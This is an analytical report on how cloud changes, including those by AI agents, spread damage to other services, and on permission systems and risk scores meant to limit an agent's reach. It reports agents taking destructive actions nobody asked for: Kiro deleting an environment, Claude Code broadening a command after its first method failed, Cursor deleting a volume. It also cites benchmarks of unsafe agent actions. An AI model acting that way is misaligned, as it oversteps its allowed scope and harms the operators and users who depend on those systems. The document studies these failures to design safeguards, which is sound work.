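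Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions occurred because companies were patching "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

Other parts of the story rest on anonymous sources. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that patches for AI-discovered flaws caused the outages (Slashdot, *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages*, 2026). An unnamed congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems could handle (quoted in Tangermann, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, 2026).

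Clayton's explanation doesn't fit every case. Microsoft traced its outage to a fix that was months old, so it wasn't an urgent patch. The FAA's disruption led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations, and Deutscher traces it to a router in Arkansas.

Some experts doubt that the outages had much in common. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, described them as cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). Downdetector received nearly six million US problem reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But it counted only three major outages over 30 days, fewer than the usual five.

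Where patching was the cause, applying many patches together could have made faults harder to predict. A team that tests each of *n* patches separately runs *n* tests, but the patches form

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs that could interact. Five patches make 10 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Most pairs will be harmless, but no team is likely to test them all under time pressure. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws quickly. He regards the disruption as a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack.

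None of these accounts describes an AI agent applying the patches. AI contributed by giving people more changes to make, and each extra change is another chance to trigger a latent defect. If the company in the earlier example made 500 configuration changes a day instead of 50, it would average one failure every 20 days instead of every 200.

Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini about a second problem: the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Without that information, a human approver adds little protection against side effects on other systems.

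### What experiments have measured

Incident reports can't show how often agents harm other services. The repair experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. About a quarter of the healthy services in their test application got worse when a language model carried out repairs directly. But the experiment only compared two ways of using a model, so it doesn't show whether an engineer or a script would have done less damage.

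Benchmarks that score only whether an agent finishes its task can miss harm along the way. Jarmak describes AgentS4D, in which Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted risks in 328 workspace tasks and ran them on 20 combinations of models and the software that operates them. In 68.0% of the 6,560 runs, the agent did something the researchers had defined in advance as unsafe. In 66.22% of all runs, it did so and also completed the task. About 97% of the unsafe runs would therefore have counted as successes on a completion score.

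Those rates come from tasks designed to include risks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. The tasks also didn't involve repairing cloud systems.

Tang and colleagues (2026), also cited by Jarmak, found milder failures in real use. In the 20,574 coding sessions they analysed, 90.5% of misalignment episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but caused no irreversible harm. In 91.49% of the cases with a visible resolution, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Jarmak points out that the study misses failures that nobody noticed. Nonlocal side effects would be especially easy to miss, since the damage appears in a system that the user may not be watching.

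### How agents differ from scripts and staff

The PocketOS incident took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone there to intervene. Ordinary automation can also act too fast for people to step in, as it did in the Google outage, so speed is more of a difference between agents and human staff than between agents and scripts.

*Parallel changes.* A company can run many agents at once, and two changes that are each safe alone could together cause an outage, as in the cache example. None of the four incidents happened this way. The best evidence that simultaneous changes are dangerous comes from outages caused by people and ordinary software.

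Of the differences between agents and scripts, choice of action has the most support from the incidents. Kiro chose to delete an environment, Claude Code switched to a broader command when its first method failed, and Cursor deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete. A script would have repeated its programmed step or stopped with an error, though engineers improvise too. People report agents deleting databases far more often than agents making sensible repairs, so the three cases show that agents sometimes choose destructive actions, but not how often.

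*Undocumented dependencies.* An agent that learns about a system from its documentation inherits its gaps and errors, as happened with Amazon's outdated wiki. Abdelwahab argues, from a host's observation rather than measurement, that people have a better sense of what a production system is for, and that they stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to keep going. Experienced engineers also miss dependencies. Cloudflare's staff didn't expect a database permission to change the contents of a file, and Claude Code identified the danger of sharing one Terraform setup before the engineer did.

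### From ordinary outages to agents

The argument for applying the outage record to agents starts from the fact that a cloud system responds to a request the same way whoever or whatever sent it. The argument therefore holds even if agents are no worse than people. Abdelwahab confirms this uniform handling for Railway, whose interface treated the agent's deletion just as it would have treated one from a deployment script. Likewise, the same firewalls would have failed if an agent had turned off Cloudflare's testing tool.

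The agent could also have caused such a failure without making a mistake, since that outage and Azure Front Door's both began with valid changes. Better judgement would therefore prevent only some of these failures.

The argument is weaker where it assumes that agents will have the necessary permissions, because few companies are likely to let an agent write global quota policies or withdraw internet routes without supervision. But an ordinary customer's access was enough to trigger the Azure and Fastly outages. Amazon also gives its tools the same permissions as their users, which suggests that some agents will receive powerful access by default.

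We also can't calculate a failure rate from published outages, because companies write detailed reports about changes that broke something, not about the far larger number that worked. We can learn from these reports which actions can cause wide damage, but not how likely an agent's next DNS edit is to do so.

No one outside these companies can yet say whether agents would cause such outages more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. A fair comparison would need the number of changes made by agents and by people. It would also need to compare changes of similar reach, because an agent that edits only test systems will look safer than an engineer who edits DNS.

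## The action classes compared, and how to recognise them

The outages offer some clues for judging an action's reach before it runs. The table groups them by what the actor changed.

| What changed | Case | Why others were affected | How fast damage spread | Did the change look harmless? | Did undoing it restore service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS record | AWS, October 2025 | they read it | almost at once | yes | partly; some services took 12 more hours |
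| Internet routes | Cloudflare, February 2026 | they needed it to run | one prefix at a time, for 50 minutes | yes | for about 800 of 1,100 prefixes |
| Configuration copied everywhere | Google, June 2025 | they read it | within seconds | routine, but with blank fields | engineers turned off the new code instead |
| Configuration copied everywhere | Cloudflare, December 2025 | they read it | about a minute | yes | yes, quickly |
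| Database permissions | Cloudflare, November 2025 | they read a file built from the result | 15 to 23 minutes | yes | engineers sent out a good file instead |
| One customer's settings | Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | a shared program read them | five to ten minutes | yes | no; servers took about 4.5 hours to reload |
| Cache servers | Slack, February 2022 | the database needed the cache | gradually, at the daily peak | yes | no |
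| Control-plane load | OpenAI, December 2024 | they shared capacity | 25 minutes | yes | yes, but the overload delayed it by over an hour |
| Traffic on shared servers | Microsoft 365, November 2026 | they shared capacity | 15 hours of quiet, then under two hours | yes | restoring older code worked; restarts didn't |

Nobody could have identified these changes by their appearance, because only Google's contained a visible mistake and nearly all safe changes look harmless too.

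When other systems read bad data, the damage usually came within minutes. It took longer at OpenAI and Microsoft, because stored answers had to expire or traffic had to rise first. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but an operator who watches for only five minutes after a change seems more likely to miss a capacity problem than a bad record.

Only Cloudflare's December outage ended soon after engineers reversed the change. A reversal restores what the actor changed, W(a) in the earlier notation, but dependent systems may have changed state by then. Restoring the original record or setting did not renew EC2's expired leases, refill Slack's empty cache, or repair the saved settings that Azure's edge servers had marked as invalid.

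### Four questions to ask before acting

The three kinds of dependence suggest three questions, and the difficulty of undoing these changes suggests another:

1. Who reads this?
2. Who needs it in order to run?
3. What capacity does it use, remove or share?
4. Does undoing it rely on something it may break?

If the answers to questions 1 to 3 name only resources inside the actor's scope, the action's effects should stay within that scope. If any answer names something outside it, or the actor doesn't know, the action needs a closer look. Question 4 is about how bad a mistake could get. For example, when a program overloaded OpenAI's API servers, the engineers needed those same servers to remove it.

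The outages that suggested these questions can't also show that the questions work. The next table tries them on four new examples.

| Action | Who reads it? | Who needs it? | What capacity? | Does undoing it rely on what it may break? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a key that ten services use to sign in to a payment system | all ten | all ten, and their users | the sign-in system, if all ten retry | yes, if the repair tool uses the same key |
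| Rename a column in a shared database table | programs whose queries name it | whoever uses those programs | the database, if the change locks the table | usually not |
| Add a Kubernetes admission webhook | the API servers | anyone who creates or changes the objects it covers | the API servers, which wait for its replies | only if the API servers fail |
| Resize one private server | nobody | nobody outside the scope | the provider's spare machines | no |

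An agent that replaces the key changes one object, but every service that still holds the old key fails once the payment system stops accepting it. Microsoft's Azure storage service had a similar failure in February 2013. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) reports that staff had forgotten to include new certificates, which computers use to prove their identity, in a software release. The old ones expired, and storage servers began having connection errors.

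The risk of changing the database table depends on the kind of edit. Renaming a column breaks programs that use the old name, and renaming it back usually repairs them. Deleting a column also deletes its data. Even adding a column, which looks safest, can affect other programs. Cloudflare's file builder listed every column in its table, so a new column would have gone into the feature file.

An admission webhook is a service that the API servers call before they save a change to the cluster. By default, Kubernetes refuses the change if the webhook doesn't reply. Suppose a webhook has to approve every new pod, and its own pods run in the same cluster. If they all crash, Kubernetes can't start replacements, because nothing is left to approve them. Existing pods keep running, so the fault may go unnoticed until one needs replacing. Changes to webhook settings never need a webhook's approval,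 so an engineer can still delete the faulty one.

The private server correctly passes the test. Resizing a server usually requires stopping and restarting it, so on the morning of 20 October 2025, when EC2 launches were failing, the server might have stayed off, which would have affected only its owner.

### A false alarm and a miss

Suppose the agent in the forty-service company cuts the time to live of the db.example.com record from 60 seconds to 30 without changing the address. The test flags the change because 38 services outside the agent's scope read the record. But every lookup still returns the right address, and the only effect is that the DNS servers get up to twice as many lookups from a few dozen services.

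Such false alarms are a bigger problem when harmful changes are rare. *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) studied about 175,000 changes that the bank ING made to its live systems in one year, and linked about 2.4% of them to serious incidents. Suppose the four questions flagged 80% of the harmful changes and 20% of the harmless ones (both figures are invented). They would flag 3,360 harmful changes and 34,160 harmless ones, so only about one flagged change in 11 would be harmful.

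Kapel and colleagues found that models trained on past changes did better than ING's existing rule-based risk score. Useful clues included the wording of the change request, the team and the machine involved. A fixed list of questions doesn't take that history into account, so it should probably be one input among several.

A failure at Google shows that the test can miss a risk. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan, Minei and colleagues, 2016) describes a site where engineers shut down one router to re-cable its power. The router carried only messages between the switches and the programs that control them, and a second router was there to take over. An engineer who asked the four questions would probably have seen no cause for concern.

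The takeover took longer than the time limit the control programs used to check on one another. Two copies of one program lost contact, and both took charge. A watchdog script ended the conflict, but a bug gave the copy left in charge wrong information about the switches. The site dropped all its traffic. The data centres behind it switched to another of Google's networks, which became overloaded.

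The mistake would have come at question 2. "Nobody, because there is a backup" is a safe answer only if someone has tested the backup under the same conditions. KL and colleagues report that Meta looks for hidden dependencies by mining correlations in its services' behaviour. That might not have helped here, since a backup that rarely takes over leaves little data.

Govindan and colleagues describe another failure that suggests reading question 4 more broadly. Engineers were testing a network link they believed was safe to test, but it was still carrying live traffic, and the control plane of the whole cluster failed. Finding the cause took a long time because the cluster's monitoring programs ran inside it and depended on the same network. An operator who can't see the damage will struggle to undo it, even if the undo command still works.

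### Studies of what causes outages

Researchers have counted the causes of outages in several ways. Their counts show how often a change comes before a failure, although their categories don't match the action classes here.

Gunawi and colleagues collected 597 outages at 32 internet services from news and company reports published between 2009 and 2015. No cause was public for 355 of them. The other 242 had 340 known causes in total, because one outage can have several. Upgrades were the most common cause at 16%, followed by network failures and bugs at 15% each, configuration at 10%, load at 9% and failures in other services at 8%. Upgrades played a part in 54 of the 242 outages, or 22%.

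The collection also contains earlier outages of the same kinds as the recent ones, although most of the software running at the time is no longer in use. A failed DNS patch took down Office 365, Outlook and Xbox together. At Google, software moved work to a data centre whose caches were empty, and a surge of requests hit the database behind them.

Govindan and colleagues had better material because they worked from internal reports. They read all 103 that Google had written over two years about large failures in its networks. In nearly 70 cases, someone was carrying out a planned operation on the part of the network that failed, though the operation wasn't always the cause.

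*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud gave for their outages in 2020. Configuration errors were the most common cause at every scale, and by a wide margin in outages that hit several regions. This fits the recent cases, in which copied settings easily crossed regional boundaries. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) similarly found that engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, made a disproportionate share of their changes after incidents in code repositories that hold a lot of configuration.

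The newest survey figures come from the Uptime Institute, which studies and certifies data centres. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, draw partly on a survey of more than 450 operators in February and March 2026. Respondents could name up to three common causes for each kind of outage:

- For major network outages, 41% of 122 respondents named failures in configuration or change management, more than named any other cause.
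- For major system and software outages, 53% of 74 respondents named software or firmware faults, and 51% named configuration or change management.

Donnellan and colleagues treat the second result as a sign that the risk is moving from operators' errors to software faults. But with 74 respondents, a gap of two percentage points amounts to one or two people.

The leading cause also depends on which outages are counted. In the institute's 2025 survey, 45% of 96 respondents blamed power for their data centre's most recent serious outage. Damaged fibre-optic cables were the most common cause of outages reported in the media that year.

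Broad labels also make the action classes hard to tell apart. The institute's list of major outages in 2025 puts Cloudflare's November outage and Azure's under "configuration error/software". A count of configuration errors therefore mixes several classes from the first table, and nobody can use it to work out the share caused by, say, permission changes.

### Why the public record gives no rates

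Companies publish detailed reports mainly about large failures. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when a problem has "broad and significant customer impact" and also meets a technical threshold, such as the failure of a significant share of control-plane requests. A DNS edit that broke three customers' websites for ten minutes wouldn't qualify. AWS lists 18 summaries, the oldest from April 2011.

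Shorter notices are more common but often useless for finding causes. Talluri and colleagues found no stated cause for about 46% of the 2020 events they examined at Azure and Google Cloud. They left AWS out of that analysis because it had given a cause for only 2.1% of its events. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CloudIR-Bench*, considered reports from nine companies and services for a public dataset and kept those from five. They excluded three because most of the reports lacked detail, and AWS because it had published so few. Many of the reports they collected contained little more than a statement that the problem was over.

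Users and operators don't always notice the same failures. When Talluri and colleagues compared official notices with public complaints, the complaints matched four of GitHub's five major failures but only two of AWS's four. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of public reports as "poor" and say their own collection doesn't represent all outages.

The bigger gap is the missing record of changes that worked. Without it, a common kind of action can look riskier than a rare one simply because it causes more outages in total. Suppose companies make a million DNS edits and 1,000 route withdrawals in a year, and ten of the edits and five of the withdrawals cause outages. The public record would show twice as many outages from DNS edits, even though a withdrawal was 500 times as likely to cause one (one in 200, compared with one in 100,000).

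Even Google's internal reports are not enough for this calculation. Govindan and colleagues mention that engineers scheduled 58 network operations in a typical week, or about 6,000 over two years. They warn readers not to divide the 70 failures by this total, which would give 1.2%. Google wrote a report only the first time a given failure happened, and the weekly figure leaves out some automated operations. In several of the 70 cases, the operation may only have coincided with the failure.

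ING's record is unusual because it includes changes that did no harm. But Kapel and colleagues counted a change as harmful only if someone had named it in the record of a serious incident, so the true share of harmful changes could be higher. They also don't report whether the damage fell on systems the team making the change was allowed to touch. There seems to be no published rate for nonlocal side effects.

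### Outages that no change started

Some large outages have nothing to do with anyone's permissions, so an account based only on harmful changes would miss them. At least three of the ten in Haranas's list for 2026 began with physical damage or failing equipment: drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Middle East, a cooling failure in the eastern United States, and a power failure at Google's London region.

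The London outage still spread in familiar ways. According to Google Cloud's incident report, engineers had disconnected one of a data centre's two main power feeds for repairs. On 20 October, a fault in an underground cable cut the other. A controller should have started the generators, but its sensors still detected voltage on the disconnected feed, on the far side of the open switch, so the generators never started. The batteries ran out within minutes, and one of the region's three zones lost power.

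The other two zones had electricity throughout, but many customers there also had problems. Google gives two main reasons. Work from the failed zone moved to the other two and used up their spare capacity, and parts of the region's control plane depended on components in the failed zone. Some customers who had paid for a second copy in another zone couldn't switch to it in time.

So the kinds of dependence apply more widely than the seven classes of action. The repair work is also a fair test of question 1. Someone who asked what reads the voltage on that feed might have found the controller, but few people would think to ask that about a switch they were opening for safety.

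### If every action affects something else

As a definition, "actions with nonlocal side effects" means little more than "actions", because nearly every change to a shared system affects something outside the actor's scope.

But the size of the reach varies, and so does what happens to the systems within it. Let *N* be the number of services outside the scope that depend on the changed resource, and *q* the share of them that fail when it changes. The expected damage is roughly

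*N* × *q*.

In the forty-service company, the wrong address and the shorter time to live are edits to the same record, and *N* is 38 for both. The wrong address soon breaks 26 services, while the other 12 keep working on their open connections, so *q* is about 0.68. With the shorter time to live, *q* is zero.

Engineers can lower *q* without changing any dependencies. One design rule that Govindan and colleagues draw from Google's failures is to "fail open", which here means that switches keep forwarding traffic when the systems that control them stop working.

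ING's figures also count against the sceptic, because a model could not have learned to identify the riskier changes if all changes were similarly dangerous. There is no natural cut-off, so a company has to choose how much expected damage it will accept without a review. It could sensibly let an agent shorten a record's time to live without approval but require approval for a new address, even though both edits write to the same record.

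## What permission systems can say about an action's reach

An AWS permission can't allow an agent to shorten a DNS record's time to live without also allowing it to enter a new address. Both edits overwrite the same record in Route 53, and no condition key can test the new contents. AWS describes condition keys as "the exact context information available for policy decisions", so a rule can't depend on a fact that has no key.

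### AWS: classes of operation

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines five access levels for AWS operations: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. Write covers creating, deleting and modifying resources, so it includes operations with very different reach. The levels below come from AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Route 53*, and the last column follows from how DNS works.

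| Route 53 operation | Access level | Who else it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| List the records in a zone | List | nobody, apart from the load it adds |
| Edit the comment on a zone | Write | nobody |
| Change a record | Write | every program that looks it up |
| Delete a health check | Write | visitors, if records use the check to redirect traffic |
| Create a zone | Write | programs in any private network attached to it |

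AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor rules that include the Permissions management access level. Following this advice would draw attention to a change like Cloudflare's database grant, but reviewers would probably check who gained access rather than which programs list the table's columns. The level also leaves out security groups, the firewall rules attached to servers, even though a wrong rule can cut a server off from everything that uses it.

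Some operations can't be limited to one resource. If AWS's tables list no resource type for an operation, the rule that grants it must cover all resources. In Route 53, these operations include creating a zone or a health check, presumably because the new object has no identifier yet.

Creating a DNS zone can break existing lookups. A private zone answers only inside the virtual networks attached to it, and takes precedence there over the public zone of the same name. If an agent creates an empty private zone for example.com and attaches it to a company's main network, lookups of db.example.com from that network fail with an error saying the name doesn't exist, even though the agent hasn't touched the original record. AWS has a permission condition that can limit which networks the new zone may be attached to. It is one of the few permission conditions that limit who is affected.

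Route 53 Profiles, which are bundles of DNS settings that many networks can share, have a similar condition that lets a permission rule restrict which networks an engineer attaches to a profile. But AWS doesn't list that condition for the operation that adds a setting to a profile, and that operation affects every network already attached. When an engineer adds a setting, a permission rule can check the setting's type, identifier, domain or, for firewall rules, priority number.

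AWS has made its permissions for editing DNS records more specific. Until September 2022, a customer could grant permission to edit all the records in a zone or none of them, according to AWS's *Amazon Route 53 announces support for DNS resource record set permissions* (2022). However, more specific permissions don't reduce the number of programs that read each record.

A company can still use resource names to record what it knows about reach. One of AWS's sample rules for Route 53 allows edits only to DNS records whose names end in "-beta.example.com". The rule limits reach fairly well if engineers use that ending only for records that no live service reads, and nobody later points a live service at one of them. A tag such as "many-readers" would be more natural than a naming scheme, but Route 53 doesn't support conditions on tags.

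### Azure: nested scopes and locks

Each Azure role assignment covers a management group, a subscription, a resource group or a single resource, and everything beneath it. Companies usually organize these groups and subscriptions by department, budget or project, so a service and the database it depends on may sit in different subscriptions. An agent whose role is confined to one subscription can therefore harm services in another.

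Azure also has resource locks, which come closer to a rule about reach. An administrator who knows that 38 services read a DNS record can lock it, and the lock applies to everyone, whatever their role, until someone with the right to manage locks removes it. One of the two kinds, a delete lock, would stop an agent from removing the record but not from entering a wrong address. The other, a read-only lock, would block every change to the record, including correct ones. Locks also cover only control-plane operations, so a lock on a database server doesn't protect the rows in its databases.

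### Kubernetes: one namespace can serve them all

Kubernetes divides most of a cluster's objects into namespaces. A Role grants rights within one namespace, while a ClusterRole can grant rights across all namespaces or over objects that don't belong to a namespace, such as nodes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends giving agents Roles that are read-only by default, and never giving them a ClusterRole that can write.

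That advice limits what an agent can change, but not how far the effects of a change spread. In most clusters, for example, the cluster's own DNS settings are a single object in the namespace kube-system. A Role can grant access to only that object, which is as narrow as a Kubernetes permission gets. An agent with that Role could still enter the wrong forwarding address and break lookups of outside names for programs in every namespace.

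Kubernetes can also use an admission policy to check the contents of a change before saving it. Podala Narasimha points out that such a policy can forbid scaling a program down to zero copies while allowing other scaling, which a Role can't do. The paper's sample policy stops agents from scaling workloads to zero, deleting them, or modifying anything in namespaces whose names begin with "kube-". But it applies only to two kinds of workload object, so it wouldn't check an edit to the DNS settings. An administrator could easily add that kind of object, but would have to anticipate the need.

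The paper's network rules would also make it hard for the agent to repair the damage. They let the agent reach only the cluster's DNS, a gateway that relays its commands, and the model it runs on. The agent looks up the model's address by name, so if it broke outside lookups, it could lose contact with the model once any cached address expired.

### Tool labels in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach cloud systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. A tool can carry four labels, which are explained in a post from the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a label is missing, programs are supposed to assume the riskier value. The last two columns show how the labels apply to two hypothetical tools.

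| Label | What it describes | Change a DNS address | Edit a zone's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | no | no |
| Destructive | whether its changes can destroy something, as opposed to only adding | yes | yes |
| Idempotent | whether repeating the same call is safe | yes | yes |
| Open-world | whether it deals with an open set of outside entities | no | no |

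The two tools get the same labels, although 38 services may depend on the address and none on the comment. The "open-world" label covers where the tool connects and whether its output might carry untrusted content. It doesn't cover which systems depend on what the tool changes, although its name sounds closest to reach.

The read-only and idempotent labels could mislead a program that had to judge an action's reach. The post gives the example of a program skipping the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool, but OpenAI's 2024 outage came from requests that were probably only reads. The post also describes an idempotent tool as safe to retry after a failure. Retries are safe for the stored data, but they can keep an overloaded system from recovering.

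The labels apply to a tool rather than to a particular call, so a call with the right address and one with the wrong address get the same labels. They are also only hints, and the project warns that an untrusted server can supply false ones. When the post appeared in March 2026, no MCP program showed the labels in its approval prompts.

The protocol has since changed in other ways. In the version dated 28 July 2026, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The group that reviews the labels lists the same four as the existing set in its charter, which Model Context Protocol publishes, and counts six proposals for changing them. Judging by their titles, most of the five proposals open in March concerned secrets, trust and unsafe output. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol.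 Until then, a company that runs both the agent and the server could put the number of dependent services in a custom field, but off-the-shelf programs would ignore it.

### The providers' own agents

Cloud providers have so far limited their operations agents mainly by who approves an action. When AWS previewed its DevOps Agent in December 2025, the agent investigated incidents and proposed repairs for engineers to carry out. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, also first previewed in 2025, had a review mode, where it waited for a person to approve its plan, and an autonomous mode, where it could act within the permissions of its own identity. Providers can widen these limits in a product update, so the launch terms are a poor guide to what the agents are allowed to do in December 2026.

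Neither arrangement depends on how far an action's effects spread. In autonomous mode, an agent allowed to edit one DNS record could change it without approval whether two or 2,000 services read it.

### A budget for blast radius

Researchers have proposed adding the missing information as a number. *Bounded Agents* gives each resource *r* a score *b*(*r*) between 0 and 1, and each agent *p* a ceiling *B*(*p*). Each action on a resource adds to the agent's spending, *c*(*p*). If *S*(*p*) is the agent's resource scope, the resources it may still change are

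{ *r* in *S*(*p*) : *b*(*r*) ≤ *B*(*p*) − *c*(*p*) }.

By default, 40% of a resource's score comes from the number of people and systems it affects, 40% from how hard the damage is to reverse, and 20% from how sensitive the data is. The paper's sample scores run from 0.14 for a user's calendar entry to 0.88 for a production database.

In the forty-service company, 38 of the 40 services depend on the DNS record, so the first factor is 0.95. If the other two are 0.2 and 0.1, the record's score is

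0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.48.

Suppose the same method gives 0.90 for the customer database and 0.12 for a private server. A main agent that may change all three starts with a ceiling of 1.00 and hands part of its task to a sub-agent, whose ceiling is by default 70% of its parent's.

| Step | Ceiling | Spent | Left | What the agent may still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The main agent starts | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | server, record, database |
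| It restarts the server | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | server, record |
| It hands over to a sub-agent | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 | server, record |
| The sub-agent edits the record | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | nothing |

The paper's monotonicity theorem states that a sub-agent is permitted to use only resources that its parent is also permitted to use. The sub-agent's scope can't be wider than the parent's, and its spending ceiling can't be higher. It also inherits everything the parent has spent, so it never has more left to spend on resources than the parent does. The proof fails if a sub-agent's recorded spending starts at zero instead.

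The result is sound, but it compares agents along one line of delegation, so it doesn't by itself limit what two sub-agents do side by side. It also doesn't show that the scores match the damage an action would do.

In the example, the sub-agent has enough budget for one edit to the record. Shortening the time to live and entering a wrong address each take 0.48 from its budget. The shorter time to live harms nobody, but the wrong address soon causes 26 services to fail, and the sub-agent can't correct it with the 0.10 it has left.

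A fixed score also cannot match a limit that changes with load. In the earlier cache example, it was safe to empty only one of 20 cache servers at 100,000 requests a second, but up to five at 40,000. Let *s* be the score of one cache server and 1.00 the ceiling. Allowing one restart but not two requires *s* to be above 0.5, while allowing five but not six requires it to be between 0.167 and 0.2, so no fixed score meets both conditions. A company that chose the safe value for the busiest hour would block four harmless restarts at night.

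*Bounded Agents* also scores types of action and requires approval for those that score high enough, but infrastructure fixes these scores at deployment too. The scores could distinguish a restart from a deletion, but not a right address from a wrong one. The paper explicitly leaves checking an action's details to other systems, and its results reflect this. In a public benchmark of attacks on agents, the full system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, mostly by forbidding combinations of actions, such as reading a private file and then sending a message outside. Of 510 attempts to do direct harm, 60.4% still succeeded, because a single permitted action was enough to do the harm.

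### Scoring each change

Other proposed systems assess each action when the agent requests it. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest dividing a measure of trust in the agent's information and intentions by a measure of how destructive the requested permission could be. The system allows the action if the ratio is high, sends it to a person if the ratio is middling, and blocks it if the ratio is low. This makes sense against hijacked agents, but it would have helped little in the outages. When Cloudflare's engineers turned off their testing tool in December 2025, their information was accurate and their intentions were good, so they deserved full trust.

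He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, score the change itself. Their agent holds no credentials and can only propose. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. Software turns it into a structured request that names the target, the conditions that must hold before and after, and a way to undo the change.
2. It attaches evidence, such as current measurements and the incident ticket.
3. It calculates a consequence score and, from that and the company's policies, decides which checks the proposal needs.
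4. If the proposal passes, the system signs a certificate that expires after a set time.
5. A separate program, the broker, compares the live system with the evidence just before it makes the change, and refuses if too much has changed.

The score is a weighted sum,

α*B* + β*P* + γ*D* + δ*I* + η*U*,

where *B* is the number of resources, services and network zones affected, *P* the extra privileges needed, *D* the sensitivity of the data, *I* the difficulty of undoing the change, and *U* the uncertainty. Restarting a program that stores no data needs only an automatic policy check. Changing a firewall rule needs several automated reviewers and human approval, and no agent may delete audit logs. The uncertainty term is a good idea, because a proposal scores higher when the system lacks the measurements to judge it.

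Step 5 could have prevented the DynamoDB outage, in which an Enactor checked a plan only once and installed it after it had gone out of date. A broker that compared the active plan with the one in the evidence would have rejected the old plan, provided nothing could change between the comparison and the write. The same recheck would have allowed Microsoft's transfer of Teams traffic in November 2026, because the dangerous load didn't arrive until 15 hours later.

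He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposed changes, five times each. Three engineers had labelled each change with the right decision and set of checks. The prototype ran on one workstation and made its changes to simulated services.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the engineers on which checks a change needed | 96.8% |
| Unsafe admissions | 0.4% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with reviewing everything | 68.2% |
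| Median delay, policy check only | 1.84 milliseconds |
| Median delay with automated reviewers | 185 milliseconds |

The delays are small enough for almost any repair. The 0.4% is harder to interpret. An agent that made 50 changes a day like those in the test would average one unsafe admission every five days, but the test included many risky changes, and most agents' work would probably be less risky.

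The larger problem is that the engineers' labels defined the right answers. Experienced engineers had judged that many of the changes behind the outages were safe, so a scorer that matched their judgments perfectly would have approved those changes too. Slack's upgrade restarted a program that held none of the cached data, so a scorer could easily have put the upgrade in the class that needs only a policy check. He and Yu acknowledge that their score may underestimate risk when dependencies are hidden.

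### Can software compute reach from a dependency map?

For a company with thousands of services, an ordinary computer needs about a second to find everything that depends on a resource, because it follows each link on the map at most once. The result is only as accurate as the map, and engineers often build maps from logs of which service calls which. Several of the links that spread harm in the outages wouldn't appear in such a log, or would look unimportant.

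| Outage | Link that spread the harm | Would a log of calls show it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | EC2's lease checks used DynamoDB | yes |
| Slack, February 2022 | the database answered when the cache couldn't | yes, but as a small share of traffic |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | a program listed a table's columns | only if it covered database queries |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Teams and Exchange shared servers | no, since neither had to call the other |
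| Google's London region, October 2026 | a generator controller read the voltage on a power feed | no |

The Slack case shows why weighting links by traffic, as GuardedAct partly does, can be misleading. The link to the database looks minor because it normally carries little traffic, but it carries all of the traffic when the cache is empty.

Errors also build up along a chain. If a map contains each real link with probability *c*, independently of the others, it contains a whole chain of *k* links with probability *c*ᵏ. If *c* is 95%, that probability is about 86% for three links and 77% for five. A service at the end of a single long chain is therefore the most likely to be missing.

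Even a complete dependency map can give an answer too broad to use. Most services in a company depend on the same login system, which in turn depends on a database, DNS and a network. Following every link from any of these soon brings in the whole company, and an agent that needed approval for every action with that reach would need it constantly. Counting only direct dependents is cruder but distinguishes better between resources. In the forty-service company, 38 services depend directly on the DNS record and none on the private server.

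Maps also go out of date. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes an inventory of what an agent may do, with a field for each tool's side effects. Its software compares versions of the inventory and correctly identified all 33 planted changes, such as a new tool or a missing approval step. But none of the six inputs to its risk score counts dependent systems. If ten more services began to read a DNS record that an agent may edit, the agent's reach would grow while its tools and permissions stayed the same, so the comparison would probably show no change.

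A company could still use a rough count of each resource's dependents with its existing permission systems. Each night, a program could count the services that had used each resource in the past month and label the resource with the number. In Kubernetes, an admission policy could then refuse an agent's edit to anything with more than, say, five dependents. The policy would have to read the label from the stored object rather than the agent's new version, or the agent could lower the number in the same edit. On AWS, a similar rule could use tags for services that support tag-based conditions. The company would have to deny the agent every permission that can change those tags, which takes some care because AWS notes that some Write operations can change tags too.

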